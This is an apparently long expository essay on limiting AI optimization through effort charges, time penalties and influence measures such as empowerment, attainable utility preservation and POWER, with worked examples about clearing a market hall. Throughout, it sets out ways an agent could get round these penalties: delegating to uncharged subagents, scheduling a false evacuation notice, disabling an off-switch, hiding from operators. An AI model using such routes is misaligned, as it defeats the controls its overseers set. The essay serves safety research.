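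Weitzman's rule gives each box a threshold, the value at which opening it is only just worth the cost, as in the ticket machine. The searcher next opens the box with the highest threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so it rises as the good outcomes become more extreme.

When an agent follows this rule, a low price can lead it to choose extreme plans, which undoes the benefit of the low price. Suppose the agent has plenty of modest plans, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and plenty of extreme plans, which achieve the task perfectly with probability 0.2 and otherwise achieve nothing. An extreme plan is worth only 0.2 on average, against 0.5 for a modest one. At a price of 0.02 per plan examined, the threshold is 0.8 for modest plans and $1 - 0.02/0.2 = 0.9$ for extreme ones, so the agent examines extreme plans until one works and never chooses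 a modest plan. The same happens at any lower price, and at higher prices up to 0.08. Above 0.08, the agent examines modest plans first. At 0.1, for instance, it takes the first modest plan that scores above about 0.55.

Charging more has a drawback too, because the compute used to choose a plan is hard to measure separately from the compute used to carry it out. Kinniment expects that any practical version would charge for all compute and would therefore favour plans that are simple to think about and quick to execute. The evacuation notice is such a plan, so a charge high enough to shorten the search also gives more weight to the notice's 5,850-token saving. Kinniment suggests building systems in which every plan takes about the same compute to execute, but warns that the two effects would be hard to control separately.

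### A charge that partly protects itself

Kinniment does not think anyone could specify a charge for thinking without loopholes, but she argues that even a charge with loopholes may deter the agent from finding them to some extent. Suppose that at every step the agent could take an action that moves some of its computation to a place where the charge doesn't apply. This escape would score extremely well, but the agent is charged for every moment of searching until it takes it. The agent therefore tends to take the first action that is good enough, which is probably not an escape.

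Penalizing an agent for thinking also penalizes its search for loopholes in the penalty. Other effort measures lack this advantage. An agent penalized only for tool calls, for example, can think for as long as it likes about how to get around the count.

Kinniment also gives the main objection. The mildness depends on the charge, so an agent that escapes the charge completely also stops being mild, and from the next step on it maximizes at full strength. If the chance of escape per step is a constant $q$, the chance of at least one escape in $n$ steps is

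$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

and this approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With a 1 percent chance per step, it is about 63 percent over 100 steps and more than 99 percent over 500. To keep the total below 1 percent over 100 steps, the chance per step has to be about one in 10,000.

A higher penalty per draw may not make escapes that rare. Suppose the top thousandth of plans are escapes. A penalty of 0.005 then gives the 1 percent chance per step. At 0.5, the highest penalty at which the agent still acts, it takes the first plan it draws, which has a one in a thousand chance of being an escape. Over 100 steps, the chance of an escape is still nearly 10 percent. Kinniment concludes that the designer would need a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps, or some additional technique.

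Each partial escape from the charge makes the next escape more likely. If the agent avoids three quarters of a charge of 0.02, the effective charge falls to 0.005, and the agent's chance of picking a plan in the top thousandth at the next step doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent. Avoiding three quarters of the remaining charge doubles the chance again. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden switches from mild to maximizing behaviour, which a designer adjusting the charge would find hard to anticipate.

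An agent that plans ahead might also look for an escape on purpose. In the ticket example, it would have to examine 1,000 plans on average to find one, for a total charge of 20 at 0.02 per plan. Without an escape, it nets 0.8 per step, compared with 1 if there were no charge for searching. Over 200 steps the difference adds up to 40, which is more than the 20 charged for the search, so searching is worthwhile. The protection works best for an agent that has a short task or doesn't care about its future charges.

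Taylor and colleagues suggested an experiment that could test part of this. They proposed building Atari-style games with glitches that a player can exploit only through a particularly clever sequence of moves. A mild agent should get a high score without using the glitches. If Kinniment is right, a charge on thinking should reduce the use of glitches that take long to find, including glitches in the charge itself. She doesn't expect a straightforward version of the charge to keep real agents mild, but calls herself weakly to moderately positive about the general direction.

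### Whose thinking counts

The most obvious way for an AI to evade a limit on its own computation is to have another system do the thinking. Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) considers an AI that has to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. It can build a second system with the same goal and no such limit, as long as it can do so within its own cycle limit. The same method defeats a limit on energy, and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a version that defeats some impact measures.

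An agent may delegate even if it doesn't dislike work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a sufficiently smart system that only gets the job done and stops may find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job itself. A commenter on Kinniment's post objected similarly that an agent that wants to think efficiently need not want its children to think efficiently. Kinniment's agent therefore has a reason to hand the maximizing to a system whose thinking isn't counted against it, which weakens the hope that the agent would be stable. Kinniment again answers that a mild agent is less likely to find this plan.

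Some agents may be unable to build a successor. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people are powerful minds who have so far failed to create successors that reliably share their goals. This limitation matters less once capable models are for sale, because an agent with internet access can delegate the search to an existing model with a single tool call.

Arbital therefore requires that a measure of mildness cover whatever the agent creates or starts. Building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild, even if it took the first AI very little effort, though building an equally mild one could. The requirement extends to what Arbital calls daemons, optimizing processes that arise inside the system or in its surroundings. If the agent lets a daemon develop because doing so is easy, the daemon's optimization should count against the agent.

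To apply that requirement, a designer has to define what counts as an optimizer. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps one part of the world at a given temperature. If thermostats don't count, an agent can add a lot of optimization to the world without building a full successor. Armstrong asks the same question about corporations, employees and a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it might be an artwork or a slow computer.

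His best attempt at a definition is that a subagent reacts to events and plans ahead. For example, a subagent would divert a meteor that would otherwise hit Earth. But an AI could program its subagents not to react in the way the definition specified, so they would not count as subagents but could still do their work.

Kinniment notes that the charge should cover thinking that an agent delegates, but not all the thinking that people do in the future. The hall example shows why it is hard to charge for the first without charging for the second, if we suppose that the agent can also start a copy of itself on a rented machine or ask the manager to solve the problem.

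| What the charge covers | A copy on a rented machine | The manager works out a solution | Forty traders consider a polite request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own processor | free | free | free |
| All machine computing that the agent causes | costly | free | free |
| All thinking that the agent causes | costly | costly | costly |

If the charge applies only to the agent's own processor, the agent can avoid it through any kind of delegation. If it applies to all machine computing, the agent can no longer avoid it by delegating to the copy, but it can still hire people. This broader charge would also cover any computing the traders later do because they moved, so even this version needs a rule about where the agent's responsibility ends.

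The polite requests are better than the notice partly because they leave each trader to decide, but charging for all thinking penalizes the agent for forty people's deliberation. The false alarm gives people little to think about, so its penalty becomes even smaller by comparison. A successful medical treatment would incur one of the largest penalties of anything an agent could do, because its patients would go on thinking for decades.

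A company could avoid part of the problem by charging for every program that runs under the agent's account, including copies and paid calls to other models. This charge would miss computing on other people's machines and work that the agent persuades someone to do for free. Taylor and colleagues treat delegation as a separate problem. If researchers could build systems with no incentive to rewrite themselves or outsource computation to the physical world, a developer might tune a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results.

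### Charging for time

Charging for elapsed time avoids the question of who did the thinking. Linda Linsefors proposed this in 2019, for an agent whose task score has a maximum. The agent chooses both its plan and the time $T$ at which the score counts, and it maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

where $U(T)$ is the task score at time $T$ and $\lambda$ is the price per unit of time. Linsefors lets the agent choose $T$ because the designer doesn't know in advance when more work will stop paying off. The price still sets an upper limit:

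$$T_{\max} = \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

If the score runs from 0 to 1 and each hour of work subtracts 0.01, the agent will never choose to work for more than 100 hours.

Linsefors prefers physical time to clock ticks or computing operations because it covers both thinking and execution and still passes when the agent delegates. An hour spent waiting for a body shop to do the painting counts as much as an hour the agent spends painting.

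A time penalty, however, does not depend on how many helpers are at work. The agent incurs the same penalty for running a thousand machines for an hour as for running one. If using more machines finishes the job sooner, it reduces the penalty, so a time penalty can reward the agent for shifting work to other machines.

It also rewards haste. One commenter on the proposal imagined an AI that needs a part for a small device. Ordering the part through normal channels would take weeks, but threatening the world with hacked nuclear weapons would make everyone at the factory work nonstop. Similarly, the evacuation notice empties the hall in minutes, while the traders might take days to answer forty requests. However, another commenter argued that deceiving people takes time, so an agent in a hurry might find honesty easier.

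After time $T$, a powerful optimizer remains with nothing to do. If it isn't sure that $T$ has passed, it will concentrate on the increasingly unlikely possibility that $T$ is still to come, and may behave more and more strangely. Linsefors therefore suggests adding a reward for being off at time $T$. She could find no objective definition of "off", so she relies on whether a person who saw the resulting world would agree that the AI and all its subagents had stopped. Without the condition on subagents, the AI could build a powerful subagent and switch itself off almost at once.

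A penalty on compute might lead an agent to shut down without an added reward for doing so. Kinniment describes an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles. When the penalty for further checking exceeds the gain, the agent does best by using no more compute, which could mean turning itself off.

### Thinking that training has already paid for

All of these proposals count search done while the agent is running, but much of the search may have been done earlier, during training. A language model's training text very probably includes stories and news reports in which a false alarm empties a building, so the model may generate the notice as quickly as the requests. It would then not need the extra 6,000 tokens of search, and the notice would again be the plan with the lower measured effort.

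This is an inference about plans, but experiments on questions give it some support. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how difficult a problem language models can solve without writing out their reasoning. The best models succeed about half the time on problems that take people more than three minutes. These problems take roughly 1,500 tokens of reasoning by o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. Measured in those tokens, the difficulty that models can handle has doubled about every 437 days over the past six years. If the trend continues, it will reach about 12,000 tokens by 2030 (range 7,200 to 22,000), twice the amount of search that protected the traders at the start.

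Some of this ability may be recall instead of reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post about the same study, acknowledges that the tests include some factual questions. The distinction hardly matters for an effort penalty, because a plan the model remembers would incur as small a penalty as one it works out silently. The choice of unit matters more, because a penalty on operations would count some of a larger model's silent work that a penalty on tokens would miss.

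The same post also contains the best evidence for charging by the token. It attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning. Earlier research found that the length of software task agents could handle when they could reason in writing doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as in the tests without written reasoning. A charge on tokens therefore falls on the kind of thinking that has contributed most to recent progress, and it would limit an agent whenever a plan is too complicated to find without writing.

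Kinniment lists the compute used in training among the questions she has not addressed. Adding it to the agent's bill would not help. If training cost $C_{\text{train}}$ and running a plan costs $C_{\text{run}}(\pi)$, the agent maximizes

$$V(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C_{\text{run}}(\pi) + C_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

The training cost is the same for every plan, including the plan of doing nothing, so the agent ranks its plans exactly as before.

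Kinniment points to an existing method for applying the charge during training, Alex Graves's adaptive computation time. It trains a network to decide how long to keep computing and penalizes it for taking longer. Experiments that charge language models for tokens use a similar penalty. But such a penalty may encourage a model to store answers instead of working them out. For a known range of questions, the fastest possible program is a lookup table, which stores answers computed in advance and generalizes badly. A model that moved in this direction would still need a lot of computation to invent a plan that nobody had thought of before, but not to use a harmful plan it had learned from people, such as raising a false alarm.

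## Attempts to define influence directly

A penalty on influence would apply even when the agent needs no search to find a harmful plan, but it requires a formula for influence. Researchers have tried to measure how much information an agent's actions can carry, how far the world departs from a baseline, and how able the agent is to achieve goals. A good formula should score the false evacuation notice well above the forty polite requests.

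### Influence as information

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent for being in a position to cause side effects easily, even if it causes none. They would rather their cleaning robot did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, whatever it means to do with the water. The measure they considered is empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings:

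$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n), \qquad I(A; S_n) = \sum_{a,x} p(a)\,p(x \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x)}$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of the agent's next $n$ actions, starting from state $s$, and $S_n$ is the state of the world $n$ steps later. Empowerment is the most information, on average, that the agent could send to a receiver who sees only $S_n$, using its actions as a code. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel.

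If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent locked in a room with eight places to stand has 3 bits of empowerment, and a key would give it more. Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment, which can teach them to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting empowerment from the reward instead.

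A channel can't carry more information than the sender puts in, so empowerment is at most the logarithm of the number of action sequences available:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) \le \log_2 |\mathcal{A}_n|$$

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much it can change them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. With two options, it has at most one bit of empowerment. If the button worked only half the time, its empowerment would fall to about 0.32 bits, although each press would still black out half a million houses on average.

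Empowerment can also overstate an agent's influence. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does in a notebook, which then holds a perfect record of the agent's choices, empowerment is at its maximum even if nobody ever reads the notebook.

In the hall, an agent that can only send or withhold the evacuation notice has one bit of influence. If each trader moves exactly when asked, an agent that can send or withhold each of the forty requests can produce $2^{40}$ different arrangements of traders, which is 40 bits. The penalty for being able to make polite requests would therefore be forty times the penalty for being able to send a false evacuation notice.

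The disagreement with action counts is even larger if the agent can write freely. A message of 200 characters, each a letter or a space, can carry up to

$$200 \times \log_2 27 \approx 951 \text{ bits}$$

Sending the message is one action, and so is pressing the blackout button. An action count rates the two equally, while empowerment rates the message at 951 and the button at 1. Neither number measures the effect, since the message could be a birthday greeting or an evacuation notice.

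The figure of 951 bits also depends on how the designer describes the situation. It assumes that the future state includes the text of the message; if the state records only whether the building is empty, the same message carries at most one bit. The designer could also replace free text with two buttons, one for the notice and one for silence, which would reduce empowerment to one bit without removing the danger. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli likewise criticize empowerment in *Conservative Agency* (2019) as too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

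Empowerment measures what an agent could do next, so an agent penalized for empowerment can reduce the penalty by destroying its own options. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a vase. While the vase is intact, the agent can break it or leave it, which gives the agent one bit of empowerment. Once the vase is broken, only one outcome is possible and empowerment is zero, so the agent has a reason to break it. Raising a false alarm in a building can also reduce the penalty, because people who have fallen for one alarm may ignore the next, which leaves the agent with less influence over the building.

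Amodei and colleagues still saw empowerment as an example of how a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence, and they left the search for a better variant to future research.

### Influence as difference from a baseline

A penalty on what the agent has changed would at least count the broken vase. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an agent that maximizes

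$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the value of the task, $R$ is the agent's impact and $\mu$ is the price of impact. This is the effort penalty with impact in place of effort. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no amount of success can make up for a very large impact.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ means the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ means it doesn't. The AI should behave so that the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people don't act differently just because they can see it running.

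Influence is hard to define directly, mainly because every action changes the whole future, moving particles by amounts that grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein don't mind if the US president's atoms are slightly further to the left, but some small differences have large results. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. They would not call this a high impact, because many minor events could have swung the vote. They therefore compare probabilities in advance, so that a change counts only if someone could have predicted it from knowing that the AI would be on.

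The comparison also needs variables, because two worlds will never match atom for atom. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". An AI that gained great power would probably disturb some of these facts, even if each is unimportant in itself. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which would reveal at once whether it was on, but it could include the electricity use of the whole county. If $V$ is the full list of values, one possible measure is

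$$R = \max_{v} \bigl| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \bigr|$$

In words, $R$ is the largest change in the probability of any single combination of values.

This formula gets weaker as the list gets longer. Suppose the list records whether the offices above the hall are occupied at noon, which the false notice is certain to change, along with ten coin tosses that the agent can't affect. No combination of values then has a probability above $2^{-10}$, so $R$ is below 0.001. With billions of uncertain facts on the list, $R$ would be practically zero for the notice. It would be large only for an AI that controlled nearly everything on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example, and adding up the differences avoids the problem:

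$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \bigl| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \bigr|$$

$D$ ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 for the notice no matter how many coin tosses are on the list. Whether $D$ differs between the notice and the requests depends on which variables are listed. The table assumes that both plans are certain to work and that the hall and the offices would otherwise have stayed full.

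| What the list records | $D$ for forty requests | $D$ for the false notice |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure in Dhaka, rotational speed of Io | about 0 | about 0 |
| Whether the offices upstairs are occupied at noon | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the hall is clear on Friday | 1 | 1 |
| Both the offices and the hall | 1 | 1 |

Only the second list works. A much longer list would probably include the offices, but it would also include the hall, so the requests would already have the maximum score. The designer has to exempt the intended effect and everything that follows from it, such as the traders' takings at their new pitches. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss such exceptions, which they need anyway to get useful work out of a low-impact AI.

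Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much difference the AI makes to a large set of utility functions. This could capture the size of an effect. If one function counts frightened people and the building holds 300, the notice changes its value by up to 300 and the requests don't change it. But someone has to choose the functions and decide how to weigh 300 frightened people against 300 moved chairs. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to include what people care about. The penalty's safety would then depend on the judgement of the kind of system it is supposed to restrain.

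Another of their proposals treats impact as detectability. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably had little impact. For an AI, the proposal measures how much data from, say, fifty years later an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on, with one answer about ten times as likely as the other. Needing less data means the impact was larger. A day after the false alarm, the fire service's log might be enough. After fifty years there may be no trace, unless the alarm hurt someone. The agent could also reduce its score by deleting the log.

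### How the choice of baseline changes behaviour

A simpler baseline than the world without the AI is the starting state. But Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent that has to keep the world as it was will resist every change, including changes made by other people. If the agent started while people were at work in an office, for example, it would have a reason to stop them from going home. The result also depends on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

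Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. The robot could collect the reward and then throw the vase away, since the vase would have been thrown away if the robot had never acted. Similarly, an agent that has cleared the hall and received its 10 points could invite the traders back.

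Turner and colleagues therefore prefer the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone incurs no further penalty, so the robot has no reason to throw it away. But this baseline also removes a good reason to undo things. After the false notice, an agent with the older baseline would benefit from sending the all-clear, because that would bring the building closer to its normal state. The stepwise baseline treats the empty building as the starting point, so the agent is penalized for sending the all-clear but not for staying silent.

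### Influence as the ability to achieve goals

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. A penalty based on a list of variables would cover this only if the list included the card. *Conservative Agency* introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses a list of auxiliary goals instead. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it incurs a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. Losing the card makes it harder to pay for things and to tidy the room, so including either goal could lead to a penalty for the kick.

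AUP relies on the idea that different abilities tend to rise and fall together. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, many products become harder to make, probably including the one its designers should have asked for. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \bigl| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr|$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The full reward is

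$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty proportional to the relative change in its abilities. Because the change is relative, the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

These numbers for the hall are invented, and each plan counts as a single action. The agent has three auxiliary goals, and the table shows the best score it could reach on each.

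| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After forty requests | After the false notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell goods in the hall today | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Get a signature from an office upstairs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean the hall floor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total change | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Total change divided by 2.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

AUP passes this test. With the task worth 10 and a penalty weight of 10, the requests score 5 and the notice scores 0.9. At weights between 11 and 20, only the requests are worth carrying out. With the penalty per action, by contrast, there was a range of weights at which only the notice was worth carrying out.

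This outcome depends on the goals. If cleaning the floor were the only one, both plans would change it from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the requests. The goals also describe only what the agent itself can do, so an injury on the stairs counts only if it limits the agent's options. If every auxiliary goal concerned files on a server, emptying the building might incur no penalty. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals often worked in small grid worlds, but nearly everything that can go wrong there also limits the agent's options.

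Turner and colleagues penalize gains in the agent's attainable scores as well as losses, so the agent is penalized even for making the floor easier to clean. They count gains because an agent that expects its operators to turn it off could raise its attainable score on every goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the paper's experiments, staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch at the first step should therefore incur a penalty of 250, but the penalty is only 1, because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second. Both choices leave its attainable score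 almost the same.

The agent in the hall could exploit this gap by scheduling the notice for noon on Friday. It could still cancel the notice one step later, so its abilities would hardly have changed. It would then do nothing, which is never penalized, and the notice would go out. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the results. This would catch the scheduled notice only if the simulation ran until Friday noon.

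### Turner's measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over a whole distribution of goals instead of a short list. They define an agent's power in state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}} \bigl[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \bigr]$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onward if its goal were $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

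If the reward for being in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With $n$ such states, its power is $n/(n+1)$. Doubling the number of states from one to two therefore adds 0.17 to power, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005. Empowerment would rise by one bit in both cases.

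Turner and colleagues give two reasons for preferring POWER to empowerment. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps $n$, and they show an environment in which its value keeps alternating as $n$ switches between odd and even. It also depends only on where the agent can end up, so it misses some of the choices along the way. Imagine two buildings, each with two corridors and two exits. In the first, each corridor leads to a different exit, so choosing a corridor also determines the exit. In the second, each corridor leads to both exits, so the agent can choose the corridor and exit separately. Empowerment is one bit in both buildings, whether measured over one step or two. But if each corridor and each exit has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best route is worth 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

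They acknowledge that someone could adjust empowerment to count whole paths, and Turner says only that POWER "seems better". The argument is convincing about an agent's options, but it doesn't show that POWER comes any closer to measuring the agent's effect on other people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

POWER also doesn't measure the influence of the evacuation notice well. Under the definition, an action seeks power if it leads to states in which the agent has more POWER. Sending the notice empties the building, which probably leaves the agent able to do less than before. An agent penalized only for gaining power could therefore send the notice freely. POWER is better suited to measuring an earlier step, such as getting access to the building's emergency mailing list, because that access would help with many goals.

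The measure depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in the off state, being off gives an agent the most power. The measure also assumes that the agent knows the best plan for every goal. Turner and colleagues observe that it seems wrong to say someone has the power to win the lottery just because some choice of ticket would win.

Their solution is to use the best plan the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could reach any of five states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the three easy states, and 0.83 if it can reach all five. This measure is more realistic, but an evaluator would have to find out which plans the agent knows. The agent's measured power also rises when it thinks of the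 false alarm, even though nothing in the building has changed.

### A second agent without the penalty

AUP penalizes changes in one particular agent's abilities. Stuart Armstrong objected that the agent can avoid the penalty by building another agent, which is a form of displaced work. In his example, a robot on a grid wants to reach a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which stands for power that the designer doesn't want it to have.

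In one version, the baseline is a world in which the robot never acts, and the penalty applies to gains in ability. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and avoids the penalty as long as it doesn't get any closer, so it has to take a 28-move detour to the blue button. A second robot could go straight there in nine moves, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19. The second robot passes close to the red button, but this adds no penalty because the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get there, and the first robot hasn't moved. The first robot has to give up control of the second, because being able to order it onto the red button would count as one of the first robot's own abilities.

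The trick is easier with the stepwise baseline. The first robot programs the second to wait for two turns after activation and then do whatever the first robot wants. During construction, the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. Afterwards it does nothing forever, which by definition incurs no penalty either. In the hall, the agent could start a second program that has no penalty, then stay idle while that program sends the notice.

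Armstrong argues that an agent can lower its measured power by restricting itself. A robot that locks its own steering can walk right past the red button because it can no longer turn toward it. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from having certain abilities, but now it only stops the robot from using them.

The twenty billion questions are less vulnerable to this trick because they compare whole worlds, so an emptied office counts as influence no matter which program emptied it. But they need a good list of variables, and AUP was meant to avoid needing one.

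Turner replied with a new version of AUP in which the agent's own task is the only auxiliary goal. An agent usually seeks power to do its task better, so penalizing every increase in that ability should make a powerful helper no longer worth building. Armstrong answered with a helper whose behaviour depends on when the agent finishes building it. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds the agent back for one turn before working on the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts work at once. The task gets done equally well either way, so comparing building with pausing at each turn shows no gain in ability. Turner largely accepted this objection. He still expected a better design to solve the problem, since earlier objections that people had called fatal turned out to be fixable, but he took the fact that this one had survived several improvements as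 some evidence that it was harder to fix.

Another reply was that building a capable helper would change the agent's prospects on many goals and so incur a large penalty. Armstrong thinks the helper could offset this by committing to help or hinder the first agent by the right amount. His grid has only one auxiliary goal, which makes the balancing easy. Balancing thousands of goals would be much harder, but a capable helper would also be better at it, and the penalty only has to be lower than the one for doing the task directly.

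A designer could also penalize any increase in anyone's ability to reach a goal, but this might give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. In the hall, it could benefit from preventing the manager from learning to move the traders herself.

### What the designer has to specify

Each definition leaves some choices to the designer.

| Measure | Variables | Baseline | Goals | Time horizon |
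|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | the future observations that count | none | none | number of steps ahead |
| Twenty billion questions | the full list of facts | the AI never came on | none, apart from the task | when to read each fact |
| AUP | the states that the auxiliary rewards depend on | doing nothing, usually step by step | the auxiliary set | discount factor and length of any simulation |
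| POWER | the states that the rewards depend on | none, but it compares actions with each other | a distribution over goals | discount factor |

Empowerment needs the fewest choices, and it rates the blackout button at one bit. AUP ranked the notice correctly in the example, but only with suitable goals.

Changing only the time horizon can move the notice's score from the highest possible value to the lowest. If the list of facts records whether the offices are occupied, $D$ is 1 at noon, when everyone is standing in the street, and 0 by the next morning, when people are back at their desks. The most lasting effect may be that they no longer trust the alarm. A measure could include this loss of trust, but someone would have to think of it before the agent sent the notice.

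## Experiments that charge models for tokens, time and tool calls

Measuring tokens, tool calls or seconds requires far fewer design choices than measuring influence, and developers already train language models to use fewer of them. They do this to save money and waiting time, not to limit a model's effects on the world. Most of the experiments use maths problems or factual questions with known answers, so they don't measure side effects. They do test whether training can lower a measure, and what gets worse when it does.

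A count can fall in three ways.

| | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest saving | The model does the same work with less | Results hold up and no other count rises |
| Cost moved elsewhere | Something uncounted does the work, or each counted unit comes to hold more | Another count rises, or the units grow |
| Falsified measurement | The reading changes but the work doesn't | A second meter that the model can't reach disagrees |

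A model can also lower its count by doing the task badly. The saving is then real, but so are the mistakes.

### How a length penalty enters the reward

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In reinforcement learning, such a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A length penalty gives a short correct attempt a higher reward than a long one.

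Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, used a reward they call the Powered Length Penalty. For an answer of $L$ tokens it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Strictly speaking this is a bonus for brevity, but training depends only on how attempts compare with each other, so it works like a penalty. The square root makes the pressure fade as answers get longer. With $\alpha$ at 4, a correct answer of 218 tokens earns 1.27 and one of 1,629 tokens earns 1.10. Between 9,000 and 13,000 tokens the difference is less than 0.01, so the model has little reason to shorten its work on problems that need that much.

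They trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, on 3,200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per solution. On the GSM8K test, the 7-billion-parameter version's answers shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6 to 90.1 percent. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its answers shrank from 12,816 tokens to about 9,060, and its accuracy barely changed, from 54.7 to 55.7 percent.

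The reward favored losing 2.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K in exchange for shorter answers. If every answer had the average length, the model would receive a reward of about 1.02 per problem before training and 1.15 after. Answers of 218 tokens would have earned a higher reward than the original answers even with accuracy as low as 80 percent. A higher $\alpha$ leads to a larger loss of accuracy. At $\alpha = 10$, the harshest setting for this model, accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, fell from 92.4 to 78.9 percent while answers shrank from 4,141 to 816 tokens.

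At the milder setting, most of the reduction looks like a real saving, because there was plenty of unnecessary text to cut. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes research which found that a model's first solution is usually correct and that later solutions add little to accuracy. Some of the token use moved into training, which the count per answer doesn't include. If training went through the 3,200 problems once, it generated up to 51 million tokens, and the trained model has to answer about 36,000 grade-school problems to save that many.

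On GSM8K, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, cut its answers from 720 tokens to 411 while its accuracy rose from 76.5 to 86.3 percent. The gain shouldn't be credited to the shorter answers. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model by reinforcement learning with no length penalty, and its accuracy also rose, from 81.2 to 85.1 percent, while its answers got slightly longer.

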